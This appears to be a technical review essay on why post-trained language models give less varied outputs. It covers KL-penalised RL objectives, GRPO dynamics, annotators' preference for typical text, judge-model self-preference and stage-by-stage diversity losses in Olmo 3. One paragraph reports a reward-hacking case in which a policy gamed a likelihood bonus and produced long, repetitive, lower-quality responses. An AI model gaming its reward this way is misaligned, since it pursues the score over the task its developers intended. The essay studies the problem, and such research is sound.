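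Differences in the spread of scores affect how common each joke becomes. Suppose the tellings of two jokes have normally distributed scores with the same average, but a standard deviation of 0.2 for one and 0.1 for the other. At β = 0.1, the target distribution makes the more variable joke 4.5 times as common, because its best tellings score higher.

The premise about training is the least secure. The gradient points towards the target, but developers may stop training long before the policy reaches it, and sampling adds noise to every step. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed the formula in small problems with 100 possible tokens and 3,000 training steps. A language model can produce vastly more texts, and almost none of them are sampled twice during training.

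Xiao and colleagues observe that stopping training early can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the policy is still moving towards the same biased target. How quickly it moves depends on the learning algorithm.

### What the learning process adds

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study training with no KL penalty. They consider a policy with a separate adjustable number for every outcome, trained in very small steps on the exact gradient. With $p_i$ for the current probability of outcome $i$, and $a_i$ for its reward minus the average reward, the log-odds of two outcomes change at the rate

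$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

A policy learns only from the outcomes it samples, and it samples common ones more often, so the update for each outcome is multiplied by that outcome's probability.

For two outcomes, the right-hand side equals $2\,p_i\,p_j\,(r_i - r_j)$, so the drift is proportional to the reward gap but slows as one outcome becomes rare. It is about 13 times slower at 98/2 than at an even split. Starting from equal shares, reaching 98.3/1.7 takes 40 times as long as reaching 60/40, and reaching 99.9/0.1 takes 15 times as long as reaching 98.3/1.7. The odds end up growing roughly in proportion to training time. Sinha and colleagues summarise the drift as linear in the reward difference, which would make the odds grow exponentially. Collapse still comes eventually, but much more slowly than it would under that summary.

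The exponential version holds for a different update rule, in which each outcome's number changes by its advantage $a_i$ without the factor $p_i$. The log-odds between two outcomes then change at a rate equal to their reward gap, so after time $t$ the original odds are multiplied by $e^{(r_i - r_j)t}$. This gives the target distribution with $β = 1/t$. For example, training without a penalty and stopping at time 10 gives the same policy as training to the optimum at $β = 0.1$. This equivalence may help explain why Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping earlier.

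The factor $p_i$ also matters when several good answers earn the same reward. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 30%, and a wrong answer 20%. The KL-penalised target would keep A and B at a ratio of 5 to 3, so they would have 62% and 37% once wrong answers fell to 1%. Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, A and B both gain while wrong answers remain, but A gains faster because it is more common. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, A has 78% and B has 21%, so the learning process has increased the ratio of A to B even though both earn the same reward.

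Sinha and colleagues say collapse is unavoidable, even with equal rewards and under any regularisation. But if every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy does not change. Their theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model. This pull grows as the policy moves away and balances the reward at the target distribution. With the penalty, the odds therefore stop growing at a finite level, although that level can be very high when β is small.

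Sinha and colleagues' clearest demonstration is a grid with two destinations of equal reward, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 routes nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, the policy kept visiting both. Because the two destinations had equal rewards, this is good evidence that weighting by frequency caused the collapse.

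In real training, chance also affects which answers gain probability. An answer with a probability of 2% is missing from 85% of groups of eight samples. When it is missing, an equally good answer in the group can gain probability, but it cannot. It may also appear more often than expected and become more likely. But if a rare answer loses probability, it appears in even fewer groups and has fewer chances to recover. A small β pulls the probabilities only weakly back to the reference odds.

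These forces usually reduce entropy, but not at every step. If $\dot z(y)$ is the rate at which training changes the adjustable number for response $y$, the policy's entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(y),\; \dot z(y)\big)$$

Entropy falls when training raises the probability of responses that are already likely. If a model tells one joke 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the reward favours the second, entropy rises until the two are equally common and then falls. GX-Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding by Cui and colleagues that entropy declines when likely actions also have high advantages.

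The idea that the update rule contributes to collapse is older than these papers. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (June 2023), TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn proposed a variant of the rule in which a fixed reward moves the policy a fixed total distance from its starting point. On larger problems, their policy did not collapse, but it was unclear whether training would converge.

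### Checked answers and learned rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and used a program to reward any correctly formatted answer equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the successful runs ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which it had also favoured before this training.

The target distribution alone can't explain this result, which GX-Chen and colleagues present as support for their argument. With tied rewards, the optimal policy keeps the original odds of 1 and 2, so it should still produce 2 sometimes unless the untrained model almost never did. It should never favour 2, but the remaining runs seem to have done so. Chance and the weighting by frequency better explain those runs.

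| Experiment | Type of reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing 1 or 2 at random (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Checked by a program | Nearly every run settled on one number |
| Finding all valid hypotheses (Sinha and colleagues) | Checked by a program | GRPO policies found 10% to 32% of them |
| Creative requests (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Learned | 4.0 kinds of answer in ten before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after |
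| General chat, Llama-2-7B (Xiao and colleagues) | Learned | Entropy of 1.05 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1 |

The hypothesis tasks included finding every causal diagram consistent with some observations. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B with GRPO and a KL penalty, but the penalty did not guarantee wide coverage. Dividing rewards by frequency raised the share of valid answers found to between 44% and 90%. Sinha and colleagues did not report the model's coverage before training, so the GRPO figures don't show how much coverage training removed. Training with verifiable rewards does not always cause collapse. Karouzos and colleagues found that a version of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model retained much of its variety.

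In theory, learned rewards should make the problem worse. A program that accepts two jokes gives both the same reward, but a reward model might score them 1.00 and 0.99. GRPO can then magnify the difference, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If each joke makes up half the group, the advantages are +1 and −1, as if the scores had been 1 and 0.

The available measurements show a much smaller effect. For the creative requests, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot conversations with a Skywork reward model. The number of distinct kinds of answer fell slightly, well within the margin of error. Average embedding distance fell by about 12%, while the variety of phrases rose. GRPO also kept about as much variety as RLOO, a similar method that does not divide by the standard deviation. The effect may have been small because the starting model had already been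 through post-training, which may have removed most of its variety.

Xiao and colleagues also found a mild effect. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 would turn a 60/40 split into 98/2 at the optimum, but in their PPO runs it lowered entropy by only 12%, probably because the policies stopped far from that optimum. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained with DPO on human preference data wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and kept reusing the same name and relationship to the patient. We can't tell from the stories alone how much of the repetition was there before DPO.

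For learned rewards, then, the objective clearly permits severe narrowing, but these experiments don't show that the reward gaps alone produce it in training. Narrowing is most severe when annotators prefer what the model was already likely to write. Suppose the reference model tells joke A 10% of the time and joke B the rest, and 60% of annotators prefer A. The target at β = 0.1 still gives B 13%. If the reference model already tells A 90% of the time, the same preference leaves B with 0.2%.

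## How annotators' taste for familiar text narrows outputs

Annotators may generally prefer text that a model was already likely to write. In *Verbalized Sampling* (ICML 2026), Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias*, meaning that people tend to choose the more familiar and predictable of two equally good answers. They argue that preference data with this bias can cause mode collapse by itself. Even a reward model that predicted annotators' choices perfectly would copy their taste for the familiar, and optimisation would then amplify it.

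The hypothesis comes from psychology. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process (processing fluency). *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) found a similar preference with images. Fifty people chose their favourite from sets of eight designs, two of which were near the middle of the set's range. They picked one of those two in 34% of trials when the designs were similar and 56% when they varied widely, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

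### From a mild taste to a large exponent

Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a response is by the log-probability that the reference model gives it. With $R$ for the true reward and $\alpha$ for the strength of the bias, they write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = R(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it has no effect on the policy. The target distribution multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha/\beta}$, the target becomes

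$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good responses, the last factor is constant, so only the power changes their relative odds. The bias shifts those odds from their reference values in favor of the most common response.

Suppose the reference model tells two equally good coffee jokes 60% and 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 0.57 from one dataset. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which raises the first joke's odds from 1.5 to about 15 and its share to 94%. The reward gap between the jokes is only 0.23, which predicts that 56% of annotators would choose the first.

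The effect is larger when there are many alternatives. If one joke starts at 10% and ninety others at 1% each, the same exponent makes the first joke about five million times as likely as any other. The policy would then almost always tell the same joke, even though the reference model was varied.

### Evidence from preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. To measure how typical each response was, they calculated its average log-probability per token under two large base models. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness rating.

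The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. By the first estimate, a response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

Most preference datasets have no separate correctness ratings. From each of four other datasets, Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs and counted how often a base model assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The ranges cover five base models.

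| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred response was more likely |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| Skywork | People and models | 58.8% to 61.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these rates as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest is 1.6 points above, within the margin of error of about 2 points. The rates are also not adjusted for quality. A base model that has learned the right answer to a question will usually assign it a higher probability than a wrong one, so part of the excess may come from annotators choosing correct answers.

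### Tokens and whole responses

The estimates of $\alpha$ do not fit the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and the estimates use the average per token. For responses of $n$ tokens, the average is the total divided by $n$, so the exponent should be

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta n}$$

The 94% in the illustration is therefore right only for answers one token long. The joke about the mugged coffee has about 15 tokens.

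| Length of each answer | Exponent | Share of an answer that starts at 60%, with one rival | Share of a joke that starts at 10%, with ninety rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 15 tokens | 1.38 | 64% | 21% |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 60% | 11% |

This is a serious problem for the claim that the measured bias explains the repeated joke. In a blog post, Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that biased data "will still lead to mode collapse", while in their paper they say only that it may. The paper's wording is safer, since any positive $\alpha$ sharpens the target, but sometimes only slightly.

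A per-token bias can still narrow outputs by favouring kinds of answer with predictable wording. Suppose a model writes two kinds of story equally often. One kind uses stock phrases, and the other can be told in many more ways, each less likely. Judging from the published figures, one standard deviation of typicality in HelpSteer is about 0.6 nats per token. If the two kinds differ by that much, the stock kind gets 0.35 points more reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, its odds rise 33-fold and its share goes from 50% to 97%.

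Explicitly rewarding likelihood can make a policy's responses repetitive. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a policy that earned a bonus for high average likelihood under the reference model whenever it passed a check on following instructions. Its average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. This repetition was within single responses, however, which could still differ from one another. The bonus was also deliberate, and annotators' preferences may contain a much weaker version of it.

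### Whether predictable text is simply better

Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, more complete or closer to what the user asked. If better answers also tend to be more predictable, the fit counts the difference in quality as typicality bias. The fit also doesn't hold length constant, so a preference for longer or shorter answers could affect the estimate.

Matching responses on quality is difficult. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to make pairs of very short stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and got less predictable stories either by raising the sampling temperature to 1.3 or by picking them from ordinary samples. They then rated eight pairs themselves without knowing which story was which.

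They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. In one of the low-scoring stories, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks why the river is missing from the map. Annotators have good reason to reject a story like this. But the sample is tiny, and the researchers chose four of the pairs for their extreme difference in predictability. Median coherence was about the same for both groups, so unpredictable stories are not always worse.

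If typical text really is better, part of the $\alpha$ term belongs in the true reward $R$. The policy would narrow just as much, because the target distribution depends only on the sum of the two. But removing the $\alpha$ term to restore variety would then make answers worse, because the term would partly reflect a preference for coherent text rather than a mere taste for the familiar.

### When models supply the labels

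Many preference labels now come from language models, which have no history of mere exposure in the psychological sense. Yet GPT-4 favoured the more typical response in UltraFeedback about as often as people did in HelpSteer2. GPT-4 may have learned people's taste, it may favour text to which it assigns high probability, or both GPT-4 and people may be responding to quality.

Some evidence suggests that models favour text that is predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' choices with people's votes on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Most of the models measured were more likely to choose an answer the more predictable it was to them, and this tendency was usually stronger than in people. For most models, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves.

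Judge models also favour answers from related models, perhaps partly because the text is familiar. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. On average, judges from a candidate's own family gave it 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. Same-family judges also assigned its text about twice the probability per token, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers do not claim that the higher probability causes the preference.

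By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges' preference for their own selections was no longer significant after adjusting for quality and for how strict each judge was. The selections were designed to carry no trace of any model's writing style, so the result leaves open whether familiar wording has an effect.

A learned reward model can have a similar preference even if its annotators don't. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This is an error in the reward model rather than a bias in its labels, so Zhang and colleagues' argument about a perfect reward model doesn't cover it. But if the policy starts from the same base model, the error could narrow its outputs in much the same way.

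If post-training also strengthened a model's preference for predictable text, using such models as judges could increase the bias with each generation. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by following two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and OLMo-2, through their training stages. Training made the models' stories more predictable. When scored by a model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and about 24% to 25% less for Zephyr.

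Post-training barely changed how the models judged stories. When they had to pick the better of two stories, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data could not rule out growth of about 5 points on pairs with the largest differences. In these small models, at least, post-training seems to change how they write much more than how they judge.

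### Separating the bias from the objective

The answer that survives might show whether annotators' taste is responsible. If it is, the policy should settle on whichever good answer the reference model already gave most often, whereas arbitrary gaps in a learned reward could favour any good answer. But the learning process also favours common answers, even with no annotators involved, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2.

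A better test would change the preference pairs and keep the objective fixed. Researchers would choose or reweight pairs so that, at equal quality, the preferred response is the more typical one half the time. They would then train one policy on these pairs and another on the original ones, starting from the same model. A second comparison would keep the original pairs and change the objective, for example to Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning, which controls variety separately from closeness to the reference model. If balancing the pairs restored most of the lost variety, annotators' taste would be the main cause of the loss. If only the new objective restored it, the main cause would be the way training amplifies reward gaps.

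The two policies would also need rewards on the same scale. Balancing the pairs could make annotators' choices split more evenly and so shrink the gaps between the fitted rewards, and smaller gaps alone would restore some variety.

No published study seems to have run this experiment. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in existing data and showed that verbalised sampling, a different way of prompting, restores some variety, but that doesn't establish what caused the loss. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of data composition to future work.

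The closest method may be *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which balances pairs for style. Some of its pairs differ in both factual accuracy and style. Others differ only in style, and for these it labels the opposite style as preferred. If a third of the pairs differ in accuracy, each style-only pair gets a weight of one half, so the style preferences cancel on average. Style can still influence training if it correlates with accuracy from pair to pair. The same method could balance pairs for log-probability instead of style.

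Researchers could also test the role of annotators' taste using preference data that nobody has judged. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines pairs in which the stronger model's response is automatically labelled as preferred. If policies trained on such pairs narrowed as much as those trained on human-judged pairs, annotators' taste would not be necessary for collapse. Researchers would still need to check that the stronger model's responses weren't also more typical.

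Training data can narrow outputs even when annotators don't prefer familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) repeats the claim that this preference, called typicality bias, is a root cause of mode collapse. But it also cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a stock story pattern, involving a lighthouse and the name Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A model can learn a pattern that frequent by imitation.

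Zhang and colleagues' own measurements also indicate that preference data can explain only part of the loss of variety. They scored the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, by average embedding distance. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before training on any preference pairs.

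## Which training stages narrow outputs, and how much of the loss is removed errors

Studies disagree about which training stage narrows outputs most. Some find the largest loss of diversity in SFT, and others find it in DPO or reinforcement learning. The studies used different models and tasks, and some did not measure the base model and so could not detect a loss during SFT.

### Early comparisons

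Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful comparison of training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used SFT to train LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO against a reward model, with β set to 0.05. They also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared their wording, embeddings and entailment.

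The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but the entailment measure showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues then compared summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. The RLHF model's summaries were again less varied than the SFT model's, but the gap was much smaller. Best-of-16 summaries were about as varied as the SFT model's or slightly more so. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, so the reward alone doesn't explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike. PPO may have moved the policy further than best-of-16 did.

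Raising the KL penalty coefficient β lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but also made summaries of the same post more alike. The loss of variety is puzzling because the target distribution approaches the more varied SFT model as β grows. The cause must therefore lie in the training process.

The same measures showed no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF on general instructions. Kirk and colleagues suspected that the measures work poorly on long answers. The SFT model's outputs may also have been narrow already, because it was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

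*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) followed a series of models through each training step. It distinguished variety in the next-token probabilities from variety in the finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Later papers also place the loss of variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite O'Mahony and colleagues as finding a loss at the reward step in creative tasks, and another study as finding one at DPO in storytelling. For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) places the loss in SFT.

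### Three lines of training from one base model

Olmo 3 allows a better comparison because its developers released the model after every training stage and trained several versions from the same base. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these models, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, and removed any written reasoning before measuring how varied the answers were.

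The models belong to three lines. Think, the reasoning version, used SFT data from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct, the general assistant, went through the same stages as Think, but its SFT data came from more sources, including several GPT models. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions differ in reward or training length.

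The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity occurred during SFT, while most of Instruct's was split between SFT and DPO. The finished models' outputs were almost equally narrow.

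In the Instruct row, SFT started from Think's SFT model rather than the base model. This round of SFT increased the variety of outputs, on average, from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. Variety rose on 13 of the 15 tasks and fell on two, both of which test how well a model follows instructions or helps with real requests.

At DPO, Instruct lost 37% of its remaining variety, while Think lost about 11%, which suggests that Instruct's larger loss wasn't only due to having more to lose. The two lines also used somewhat different preference pairs, so the difference could come from the pairs, the starting model, or both.

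The averages combine tasks with very different results. For Instruct, DPO removed 63% of the base model's variety when the task was to predict a program's output, but added 21% on GSM8K's school maths problems. Reinforcement learning then removed 37% on GSM8K, more than DPO had added.

As on story prompts, wording generally became more varied while meaning became less varied. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the n-gram measure rose from 0.42 for the base model to 0.58 for each finished model, while embedding distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that training increased variety. On most of the maths tasks, both wording and meaning became less varied.

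### How much RL-Zero shows

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm by itself, because most of these models had learned little, and a policy that has hardly changed will keep its variety. Those models got 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model judging their stories preferred them to the base model's only about half the time.

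Two of the versions did improve, which makes them more informative. One trained on instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Its success on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, rose from 45% to 60%, and its outputs there became slightly more varied. Another trained for longer on code, and its success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from about 2% to 67%. Its programs as a whole were as varied as the base model's, but the correct ones were more alike, with an average distance of 0.07 instead of 0.12. (The correct programs came from different sets of problems, so this comparison is rough.)

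### Why SFT can narrow or widen

SFT trains a model to imitate its data, so the variety of the data should matter more than the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested this by dividing the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. For example, if people split evenly between two answers to a survey question, two people agree half the time. If a model gives one of those answers 90% of the time and the other 10%, two of its answers match 82% of the time, a ratio of 1.64.

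Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on enough of people's answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured similarity of structure instead of exact matches, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. At least one model therefore began below 1, with more variety than the human programmers. SFT moved both the high and the low ratios towards 1.

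They also proved a limit on how wrong the variety can be. With $p$ for the distribution behind the training data, $q$ for the model, and $C$ for the chance that two draws match,

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

SFT reduces this divergence, so a model that fits its data well enough must also have about the right variety. But the bound is loose. In the survey example, it allows the two chances to differ by as much as 0.71, and they differ by 0.32. With little data, SFT can leave a model too narrow or too varied.

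This standard treats the variety in the training data as the right variety. A model that learns from two teachers who nearly always solve a problem the same way will do so too, and by this standard it is perfectly calibrated. This fits Think's steep loss of variety in SFT and the partial recovery when Instruct's SFT drew on more sources. Separately, *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can reduce the narrowing.

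Nobody has rerun Olmo's SFT with only the number of teachers changed. Instruct's data also left out the written reasoning and added other kinds of task, and any of these changes might have contributed to the gain in variety. DPO then removed most of that gain, so Instruct did not end up with more variety.

### Answering without written reasoning

The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format could itself make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer immediately. They report that variety did not recover on any task and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

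Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. For the finished Think model, the average distance between summaries of the same Reddit post doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The two sets of news summaries also became more varied. On the other twelve tasks, the average distance was 0.12 with or without the reasoning.

The extra variety in the summaries may not be worth having. A judge preferred Think's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it. Removing the reasoning also lowered accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. Think had learned to reason before answering, so removing the reasoning puts it in an unfamiliar situation, and some of the new variety is probably error.

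Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, may also reduce variety. *The Price of Format* (2025) attributes some of the loss to them, and removing the reasoning doesn't test for their effect.

The Olmo results are also limited as evidence about RLHF, because none of the models was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human choices. The older summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues tests that stage more directly. Larger models might also behave differently. The low sampling temperature is a smaller concern, since the base model's average distance was only 11% lower than at its recommended settings, but this comparison was not repeated for the finished models.

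### The case that training mostly removes bad answers

A base model often continues a question with another question or with irrelevant text. Training it to stop doing this makes its outputs less varied, but the lost outputs were not useful. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the loss comes from this and from trained models often putting into one long answer the information that a base model would spread over several.

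Suppose a base model answers a question about time management with one of six tips, while a trained model lists all six every time. The trained model's answers are nearly identical to each other, but each user learns more.

Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat, its RLHF-trained version, by sampling five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the controversial questions, the average share of words that two answers had in common rose from 17% to 36%, and average length rose from 37 words to 412. GPT-4's helpfulness rating rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5.

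To show what had disappeared, GPT-4 rated how much of each base model answer to the open-ended requests was also covered by the Chat model's answer. Base answers with information missing from the Chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones tended to repeat what the Chat answer included. On the controversial questions, most base answers were a plain yes or no, while most Chat answers presented both sides.

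Longer texts share more words by chance, which could explain some of the extra similarity. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were about a quarter as long as the Chat model's and even more alike, sharing 45% of their words, so length can't explain all of it.

Lake and colleagues also prompted the base model with example answers and hints about content. Its answers were then as similar to the Chat model's as the Chat model's were to one another. Training therefore seems to have selected a kind of answer that the base model could already write.

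This explanation works well for requests for information but not for jokes or stories, because readers don't want one story that combines five plots. The evidence also relies on GPT-4 to judge helpfulness, and GPT-4 may rate a 37-word answer with an unusual point low just because it is short.

### More good answers and more duplicates

A user who wants many different outputs cares how many good ones there are, which depends on quality as well as variety. Shypula and colleagues sampled 32 programs for each of their open-ended programming tasks. Under their measure, which accounts for whether the programs work, models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning scored higher than SFT models.

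Among working programs alone, however, the ranking reversed, and preference-trained models produced more duplicates. Both findings can be true. Suppose that, in 32 attempts each, an SFT model writes 10 working programs, 8 of them different, and a model trained with reinforcement learning writes 24, 12 of them different. The second model repeats itself more but gives the user four more distinct working programs.

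The size of the gain depends on the scoring rule. The pairwise version of the measure counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model could score higher after training even if all its working programs had become identical. For example, the score is about 0.19 if one program in ten works and the working ones all differ, but about 0.5 if half work and those are all identical.

The measure for stories has a similar problem because it multiplies the quality scores of two stories by how different they are. If each story's quality rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the difference falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the combined score rises from 0.13 to 0.24, even though the stories are far more alike. In the actual results, reinforcement learning raised the combined score relative to SFT, while the difference between stories fell sharply. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much variety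 a reader would give up for better writing, and the formula's weighting of the two is arbitrary.

### Narrowing among correct answers

If training only removed errors, the correct answers should be as varied afterwards as before. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on six tasks where a program can verify the answer. They measured the average distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, then between the correct ones only. The fall in distance between correct answers, divided by the fall between all answers, estimates the share of the narrowing that removing errors doesn't explain.

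According to their summary, this share is under 10% on HumanEval, 57% to 64% on maths and 83% on IFEval. Calculating it from their published distances for the finished Instruct model gives a similar range.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 10% |
| MATH geometry | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.15 → 0.09 | 60% |
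| MBPP (code) | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 62% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.17 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 65% |
| MATH algebra | 0.15 → 0.06 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 70% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.33 → 0.16 | 91% |

For MBPP, another set of programming problems, the share is given as 38% in the paper's text. The distances imply 62%, so the two parts may be swapped in the text.

At the high end of the range, removing errors accounts for most of the lost variety on HumanEval because the base model mostly wrote broken code, and code can fail in many ways. At the low end is IFEval, where an answer passes if it meets constraints such as a word limit, whatever else it contains. Failed answers were hardly more varied than successful ones, so removing them explains little of the loss.

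The estimate is also least reliable on HumanEval. The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. The comparison between correct answers includes only problems that a model solved at least twice, and for a weak model those will mostly be easy problems. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the base model's diversity figure is too low, and the true share is higher than 10%. Some HumanEval problems also overlap with the training data, which could make the finished models' solutions more uniform.

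Removed errors account for most of the loss on one of the six tasks and less than half on the other five. Neither explanation of the narrowing is enough by itself, even for maths, where training removes many wrong answers.

None of the six tasks is creative, and a story can't be correct in this sense. For story prompts, the embedding-based Vendi score fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for both finished models, while a judge preferred the finished models' stories over 97% of the time. The loss of the base model's bad stories, which readers may well welcome, doesn't explain why the good ones should resemble one another. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that stories became less varied in their emotional arcs and types of opening, even when the training method was meant to preserve variety. This lost variety can't be counted as removed errors, because opening a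 story with dialogue or with the weather isn't a mistake.

### The cost for repeated sampling

Narrow outputs also affect accuracy when developers combine several samples from a model, as in majority voting, which keeps the most common answer to a question. Suppose two models each get 60% of single attempts right. The first is right 60% of the time on every question, and its errors are scattered over many answers, so a vote over 16 attempts will almost always be right. The second repeats the same answer every time it is asked a given question, and that answer is right for 60% of the questions, so voting leaves its accuracy at 60%.

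On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's score from 56% to 80%. The RL-Zero models gained 22 to 26 points, and Think gained 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical answers. But Think already scored 93% without voting, and no model found a right answer in 16 attempts on more than 97% of the problems, so Think had little room to improve.

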